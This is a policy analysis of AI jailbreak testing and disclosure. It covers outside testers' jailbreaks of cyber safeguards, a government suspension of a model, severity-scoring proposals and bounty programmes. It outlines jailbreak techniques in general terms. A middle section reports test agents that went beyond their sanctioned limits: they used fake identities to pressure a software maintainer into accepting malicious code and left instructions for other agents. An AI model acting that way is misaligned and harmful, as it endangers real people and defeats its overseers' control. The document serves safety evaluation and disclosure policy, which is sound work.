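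### The two accounts of Fable 5

AISI developed a jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards within a few hours of getting access. Yet Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published shortly after the model's launch, that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both can be true because of what Anthropic means by "universal".

In its system card for the model, Anthropic defines a universal cyber jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Anthropic's tests use complete tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. AISI's first jailbreak got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, but could not reliably get it to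 complete a long task.

The jailbreak therefore covered more than one subject but did not reliably help an attacker from start to finish. It might have come closer to counting as universal under the definition Anthropic used for its biology safeguards, which was based on answers to questions. AISI did not report the share of questions on which the jailbreak worked, so whether it would have met that definition is unknown.

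The word "yet" in Anthropic's statement also matters because AISI was still testing when the model went on sale, and was working on changes that might make the attack succeed on long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They lasted a few hours before the model gave a harmful answer to a single question, but they had prevented the attack from completing a long task for as long as AISI had been able to test them.

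Other testers had less success, but many of them attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five trying AISI's automated method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
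| 10a Labs | The classifiers | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The bounty figures are less impressive than they look because participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it, as Anthropic's own automated attacker could. The public jailbreaks the unnamed partner tried all failed on single requests, while AISI got harmful answers within hours using a jailbreak it had developed for the purpose.

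Trajectory Labs partly retested the safeguards. The firm had developed its Firefox attack against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Anthropic's changes had made the attack harder but had not stopped it. Anthropic does not describe any specific pre-release repair for AISI's jailbreak, or any retest. It said it would keep improving the system and working with AISI.

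AISI found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Fable 5, but it warned against comparing the models' safety on this basis. Its time with Fable 5 was short, and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during the test. It had several rounds of testing with GPT-5.6 Sol and detailed information about that model's safeguards.

### What outside testing can establish

These cases strongly support outside testing. AISI gave OpenAI working attacks so the company could fix the weaknesses before criminals could exploit them. It also gave the public a reason to doubt reassuring results from other tests. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for publishing findings that made their products look worse.

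Government testers can also use what they learn from one company's safeguards to attack another's. AISI has worked with CAISI on the safeguards of two competing companies, using tools and information that the companies do not make public. Few private researchers would get that much help from both.

A short test can expose a serious weakness, as it did with GPT-5.5, but failing to find a jailbreak in a few hours is weak evidence that none exists. A developer that gives testers little time is therefore more likely to get a favourable result, even if it doesn't intend to. This bias is strongest for new kinds of product, because testers may spend much of their time building the test.

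Confidentiality keeps criminals from getting working jailbreaks, but it also prevents other researchers from checking how serious a finding was. AISI's results for Fable 5 appeared as a short statement in Anthropic's system card, with no success rates. A tester could publish success rates without revealing how the attack worked.

Testers' dependence on the company's consent is harder to fix. A company can launch a model before the testers finish, as Anthropic did, or before they have checked the repairs, as OpenAI did. It can also stop inviting a tester whose findings it dislikes. The European Commission can now demand access to a model, but neither AISI nor CAISI can do so under a voluntary agreement.

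The agencies also need enough skilled staff and stable leadership. According to Axios, Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. Each new agreement adds models to test. AISI signed a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI announced its three agreements. The agencies can share some of the work. AISI reported that they jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

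The most useful change would be for the original testing agreement to reserve time for a retest. A company could promise that if testers find a universal jailbreak, it will give them the repaired launch version and a fixed number of days to attack it. The company could still release the model after a second failure, but it would have to base that decision on test results from the repaired version.

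### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, models being tested with fewer safeguards began attacking real targets. In late July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to achieve a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

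According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. An agent also left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the challenge, and some of them found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

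The agents used the internet connection that AISI had provided and did not break out of the isolated computers on which AISI ran them. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. Some of the instructions were also wrong, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. This was only part of the explanation, because agents sometimes did the same thing when the instructions were correct.

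Nobody was watching the agents live. AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when a test machine sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the first unsanctioned actions.

A different mistake caused four incidents with Anthropic's models, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

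AISI has since decided to stop granting internet access by default and to require testers to justify it for each evaluation. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

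A rule about justifying access would not have prevented the incidents at Anthropic's partner, because the people running those tests thought there was no connection. Testers also need to check from inside the test environment that the connection is closed, and repeat this whenever the configuration changes.

Stricter controls may make an agent seem less capable than it is, because they can prevent it from downloading ordinary hacking tools. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying approved tools in advance or building copies of the websites the agent is likely to need. Jailbreak tests of agents need the same precautions, even if every safeguard is on at the start, because a successful jailbreak can produce an agent that no longer refuses to carry out attacks.

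## Judging a jailbreak found after release

Testing before release can't find every jailbreak, so someone has to judge the ones that turn up later. A new jailbreak might require a routine fix, tighter access or withdrawing the model, and the developer may have only days to choose. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and they had no agreed way to settle it. The model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

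### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after outside testers had failed to find what the company counted as a universal jailbreak. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its strongest models in cyber defence, and sold access to Fable 5 through its cloud service.

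The Commerce Department responded with an export-control directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

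Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic traced the directive to the Amazon report, not to a separate jailbreak that an AI researcher announced publicly soon after the launch. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals. The classifiers that protect against the most serious risks run separately, so they were still working.

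### The arguments for and against the suspension

The directive gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. The administration said publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a report. Anthropic described the model underneath Fable 5 as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A narrow jailbreak can also lead to a broader one. Before launch, AISI extended its own jailbreak from single questions to some multi-step tasks in about two days. Officials could not have known on 12 June how far the Amazon technique could be extended.

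Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for findings like this, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

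Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that the review process in the executive order of 2 June was apparently not yet in place. It also found it ironic that Anthropic had spent months warning about the dangers of its Mythos models and now had to argue that existing models could do the same things. The two positions are compatible, however, because a model can have exceptional abilities that a particular jailbreak doesn't give access to.

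By 30 June, Anthropic had better evidence. It reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, had also found the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight other models it tested on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. An attacker with access to Haiku 4.5 would have had little reason to jailbreak Fable 5 for that code.

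This comparison strongly supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon's examples were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, which may be capable of more than those examples showed. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a stake in the result.

On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it also disclosed the exploit code. The categories it published in July class exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The safeguards still seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, although it gave attackers no new ability.

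On the evidence now public, a worldwide suspension was out of proportion to the finding. A pause of a few days for joint testing would have been easier to defend, since Anthropic needed time to produce its comparison. The order also fit the threat poorly, because it would have let an American criminal keep using the model while locking out a foreign security engineer at Anthropic.

### The repaired classifier and its cost

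Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't cover variations designed to evade the classifier.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon's red team also worked on the repair. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the latest safeguards further reduced the risk of misuse. Herzog did not comment on Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor.

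The new classifier wrongly flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, though Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Some false alarms were almost unavoidable, because if the technique mostly produced routine defensive work, a classifier that blocks it will also block people doing that work for good reasons.

*Claude Fable 5*, AWS's documentation page for the model, warns customers that it refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and advises them to design their software for frequent refusals. Customers aren't charged if a classifier blocks a request before the model starts answering, but if the block comes partway through, they pay for the text already generated. Anthropic later reduced the problem, and in its tests Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding.

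By Anthropic's own account, the repair prevented little harm, since attackers could get the same help from weaker models. It helped get the model back on sale. A developer under pressure from a government may find it easier to block more requests than to prove that a jailbreak is harmless. An agreed measure of severity would make such proof more realistic.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

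Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic began drafting a similar scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only cybersecurity. A grader scores the jailbreak on each of four axes.

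Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if many answers are wrong and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the correct ones.

Breadth of capability gain is the range of targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

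Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The relevant skill is in using language models, rather than the hacking skill considered under capability gain. A jailbreak that helps even expert hackers could therefore score low here if it takes many careful attempts to work.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. The score is highest if the technique is already public or effectively public, and 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

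The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the grader doesn't score the other axes.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores suits such a scale if each point multiplies the risk by a similar amount. For example, if each point doubled the risk, 3 points for capability gain and 2 for breadth would multiply it by 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, or 32. Without the rule about stopping at zero, a jailbreak that gains the attacker nothing could still get a high total for being well known and easy to use, even though it adds no risk.

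A simple sum also lets a low score on one axis offset a high score on another. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak might give experts a devastating new ability but work on a single target, take some effort and remain secret. It would score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Another that gives a slight advantage on several tasks and is fairly easy to use and find would also score 5 (1 + 1 + 2 + 1), although most security teams would want to hear about the first one sooner.

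The draft deals with this by treating the calculated level as a floor. Graders may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible grounds for raising a level:

- A single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick remedy, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
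- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings.

Graders could raise the secret jailbreak in the example by a level on the first ground. The list of grounds is not exhaustive, so they have a lot of discretion to raise levels.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, as CJS-0 because the demonstration comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

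### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic's most instructive example is a hypothetical in which someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Anthropic sets two versions of the story in December 2021 and assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell at that point. The jailbreak lets an attacker find a flaw in a huge number of systems before their owners can protect them. The capability gain is high, so the jailbreak is severe.

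In another version, someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it, so capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both versions, but the score differs because the attacker now has better alternatives.

A severity score needs a date, a list of the tools the grader used for comparison, and a precise description of the help the model gave. Suppose a jailbreak happened a week after Log4Shell became public, when many organisations had not yet installed the patch. Help finding the flaw would have been almost useless to an attacker, but reliable code for exploiting it across different systems could still have been very useful. A grader who looked only at whether the flaw was public would have scored the exploit code too low.

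### Scoring the Amazon report

The table applies the draft scale to the Amazon report, using the facts that Anthropic published.

| Axis | Relevant facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique found several flaws, but produced exploit code for only one | Above 0 if it works on different kinds of flaw |
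| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but the model demonstrated an exploit only once | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | The report was private at first, but Anthropic described the basic idea publicly on 12 June | Low at first, then higher |

If capability gain is 0, the report is rated CJS-0 despite the uncertainty about the other scores. The government could accept every other fact in Anthropic's account and still reach a very different rating by disputing the capability gain.

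If the same technique also led Fable 5 to find a serious flaw that no other public model could find, capability gain would rise above 0 and the other three scores would then count. The total could be fairly high because the technique was simple and its outline was public. A new and critical flaw in widely used software would also be a reason to raise the level further.

To rule this out, testers would have to run the technique on code Amazon had not used, including some with very difficult flaws. They would also give other models the same code and the same number of attempts, without telling them where to look. The code should be new enough that none of the models could have learned the flaws in training. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but the specific results it published concern the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

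### The CNAS alternative

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Like Anthropic's, it has four axes, and the two sets partly overlap.

| What a grader wants to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
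| Does it work over long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Who can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The biggest difference is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that works throughout a conversation or while the model acts as an agent. Depth would have helped describe AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked much better on single questions than on long tasks. Anthropic's draft touches on depth only under breadth, where it notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

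CNAS's axes also work for biology or any other field. But CNAS proposes no scores and no way to combine the axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about what to do. Anthropic's draft gives a clearer answer, but some of its precision is false.

CNAS is more specific about procedure. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test the attack on models from across the industry, judge its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what to make public. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.

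The response would depend on the jailbreak's severity. The mildest option is to patch it. A developer could go further by fixing its safeguards more generally, restricting access to users with verified identities or withdrawing the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful if other models were about to gain the same ability anyway.

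For the Amazon report, this process would have required a comparison with other companies' models, which was missing on 12 June. If officials had confirmed Anthropic's results, a patch would have been enough. The process might still be too slow for a dangerous jailbreak, and CNAS sets no deadlines for its steps. A workable version would need a rule for the first day or two, when nobody yet knows how serious the finding is.

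### Developers as their own graders

A developer that grades a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to choose a low score. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers and has good contacts with them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers still dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

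Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software companies maintaining the system that scores their own vulnerabilities, which some of them do. It favours an existing body with a wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as from NIST and the National Security Agency. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on which body takes over.

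The floor in Anthropic's draft stops a developer from lowering the final level, but it offers less protection than it seems to because the developer still chooses the four scores that produce that level. The capability gain score is the most open to wishful thinking, because a 0 ends the assessment. A developer could also compare its model with an unusually capable rival or test only the easiest examples.

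The simplest remedy is to have someone else reproduce the comparison. The developer could propose a score, but it would publish its reasons for the score on each axis and give CAISI, AISI or another evaluator enough material to check them. The person who reported the jailbreak should also be able to submit a score. If the two scores differed by more than one level, an outside evaluator could decide.

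Leaving the judgment entirely to a government would create different problems. The June directive came without a detailed explanation, so neither Anthropic nor the public could check the officials' reasoning. A government may also be in a dispute with the company or depend on its products. Its assessment should meet the same standard of evidence, even if some of it has to stay secret.

### Severity that falls as rivals improve

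The Log4Shell example leads to a harder objection, which is that a jailbreak's severity can fall to zero without anyone fixing it if a competitor releases a model with the same abilities.

Anthropic has a good argument for measuring severity this way. If any attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model prevents little harm and keeps defenders from using that model to find and repair flaws. A developer also has limited staff, who should work first on jailbreaks that give attackers help they can't get elsewhere.

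But the rule works badly if every developer applies it at once. Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and one jailbreak works on all of them. Each company could score the jailbreak 0 for its own model, on the grounds that attackers can already get the same help from the other four. Together, the five models would have given attackers a major new ability, yet no company would have a severe jailbreak to fix.

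The way to avoid this circle is to compare a jailbroken model only with help that attackers can get without a jailbreak. On 12 June, Anthropic said the Amazon findings passed this test because other models found the vulnerabilities without a bypass. The draft's description of capability gain is less clear about whether a model that attackers must first jailbreak counts as an existing tool.

Some capable models are cheap to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports two that were jailbroken for under $300, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If graders count any ability that a $300 jailbreak unlocks as widely available, the companies with the weakest safeguards will set the standard for everyone else. Graders do have to include the abilities of models with published weights in the baseline, because nobody can recall those models.

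0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its score from 0 to 10 is

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD),

where BV is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects and BM is the share of tested models. The other two terms reflect how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every vendor and model gets 4 points from its spread alone. One that works on one vendor in five and one model in ten gets 0.65.

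0DIN's score reflects how much of the industry has to repair its products, while Anthropic's reflects how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. A government needs to know both. It should also track what attackers can do in total, since that can grow from year to year even if every individual jailbreak scores low.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Resilient Cyber also questions whether response times can be based on a severity score. US agencies used to base their deadlines for fixing software flaws largely on CVSS scores. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since replaced that approach with a decision framework, because a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet.

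Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, as none of its axes records whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. Yet Anthropic's 30 June example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were actively using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Graders could raise the level in such a case at their discretion, but evidence of real misuse probably deserves its own rule.

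The consequences also depend on where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer usually can't see every customer's setup, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

An overall score is still useful as a common starting point. It is most helpful alongside the four separate scores, which show people deciding how to respond whether a jailbreak is serious because it is powerful or because it is widespread.

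### The scale since July

Anthropic proposed using the scale to decide its own responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming the severity. The promise includes no deadline for that confirmation, so a long argument about the score could delay the response. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

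AWS welcomed the draft as a "first structure" for rating and responding to issues with cyber-capable models, but no developer or government appears to have formally adopted the July version. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

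The Forum's proposal could spare governments from translating between companies' scales. It does not settle who should grade jailbreaks, because the Forum's members are the developers themselves.

A new standards body might take on that role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. This would be an important difference, because a federal agency supervises the brokers' regulator. Without similar supervision, the new body would face the same doubts as a company that evaluates itself.

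### Changes to government testing

When the export controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government. The most important for release testing is to give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work with the evaluators during the tests. The executive order of 2 June had asked agencies only to measure capabilities. The new commitment adds safeguard testing, which would have mattered more for Fable 5.

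Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the repaired safeguards so that others can test them. CAISI retested the safeguards before Fable 5 returned, but AISI did not get to check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. If Anthropic keeps its promise, retests will no longer depend on whether there is time for them before a launch.

The other two commitments are to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard for security and evaluation. None of the four specifies a minimum testing period or defines a "significant" jailbreak. An agreed severity scale could supply that definition. For instance, a commitment could require notification within a day for any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above.

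The episode's effect on government policy is less clear. The administration had already planned voluntary testing in the June order. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Those break-ins may have influenced officials at least as much as the Fable 5 dispute.

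Testing before release remains voluntary in the United States, although some of the companies involved now want that to change. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft, which worked with Anthropic to draft the scale, called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to set standards for safety and robustness. Under such a law, officials would have examined Fable 5's safeguards before 9 June and would have had their own results to compare with Amazon's report.

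## Reporting channels and legal protection for researchers

A severity scale is useful only if findings reach someone who can grade them. Suppose a university researcher builds a program that finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, and the jailbreak works on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The four developers and the governments that test their models need to know about it. The researcher can apply to bounty programmes at two of the developers, may never hear back from the other two, and has to work out alone which government office to tell.

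### Getting a report to the developer

Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which cover ordinary security flaws such as access to other people's accounts.

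xAI asks researchers to email its safety team about problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on feedback buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried Google's buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but can't describe the method behind it or find out what happened to the report.

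Both sides have evidence for their view of repairs. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon technique in about two weeks, but AISI kept jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's repairs. Even if Google is right that repairs take a long time, that is a reason for developers to hear about jailbreaks early.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a record of a warning could help someone prove negligence later. As indirect evidence, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

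### The programmes compared

The table shows what each developer offers an outsider who has found a jailbreak.

| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Secrecy | Top payment | Who grades severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | OpenAI, with an unpublished rubric |
| Anthropic biology bounty | Universal biological jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | $35,000 | Anthropic, with an unpublished rubric |
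| Anthropic cyber channel | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | None, but the researcher coordinates the timing of publication | Nothing | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |
| Google, Meta and xAI | None in their vulnerability programmes | Not applicable | Nothing | Nobody outside the company can tell |

In July OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the full reward for one prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. A researcher who got four answers could receive a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

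Anthropic pays on a sliding scale for detailed and accurate answers, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic gives participants free access to a test copy with the same classifiers as its latest model, so they don't have to risk their own accounts. But it judges submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion".

Rewards for jailbreaks are low by the standards of software security. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw in its products (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A universal jailbreak for biological weapons earns less than a third of that. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market, yet it pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

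Some jailbreaks don't fit any of these programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies' own descriptions mention only biology. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks, with case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A researcher with a chemical-weapons jailbreak for ChatGPT would need such an exception to qualify.

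Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a public form for universal biological jailbreaks, and the company accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they say people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a jailbreak safely. But the form comes with no promise of a reply, a deadline or permission to publish.

### Open for cyber, closed for biology

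Anthropic opened its cyber reporting channel in July, shortly after Fable 5 returned to the market. Researchers don't sign anything. They may publish once they agree on the timing with the company, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

The biology bounty has almost the opposite rules. Participants may disclose that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to discuss the test questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

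Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the US government's directive took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing supports their explanation, but the risks in the two fields also differ. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, the software's owner can usually patch it, but there is no equivalent way to protect people from a published recipe for a pathogen.

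There are also good reasons to keep jailbreaks themselves secret. A software patch normally closes a particular hole, but a retrained classifier may stop only the versions of a jailbreak that the developer tried. A description of a "fixed" jailbreak can therefore help someone find a variant that works. An old jailbreak can also work on another company's model or on a later one, as the public DeepSeek jailbreak did. Models with published weights stay vulnerable because nobody can patch every copy.

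These are strong reasons to withhold prompts and harmful answers, perhaps permanently, but they don't justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the repair took. In February, AISI withheld the code and working prompts of its automated attack but reported the success rates and costs. A bounty participant who found an equally serious jailbreak would have needed permission to publish even those figures.

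Anthropic accepts deadlines for ordinary software flaws. In November, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Thirty days may be too short for a difficult jailbreak, but the biology bounty sets no time limit.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers would publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Companies could do all this without waiting for a new institution.

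### Reaching other developers and governments

The order of reports matters for the researcher whose jailbreak works on four models, who might no longer be free to tell Google after signing OpenAI's agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the researcher's legal position ambiguous. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find ordinary security flaws to report them separately to every affected company, and promises never to restrict such reports. Its biology bounty includes no such promise, so a researcher would have to get written permission before signing or tell the other companies first.

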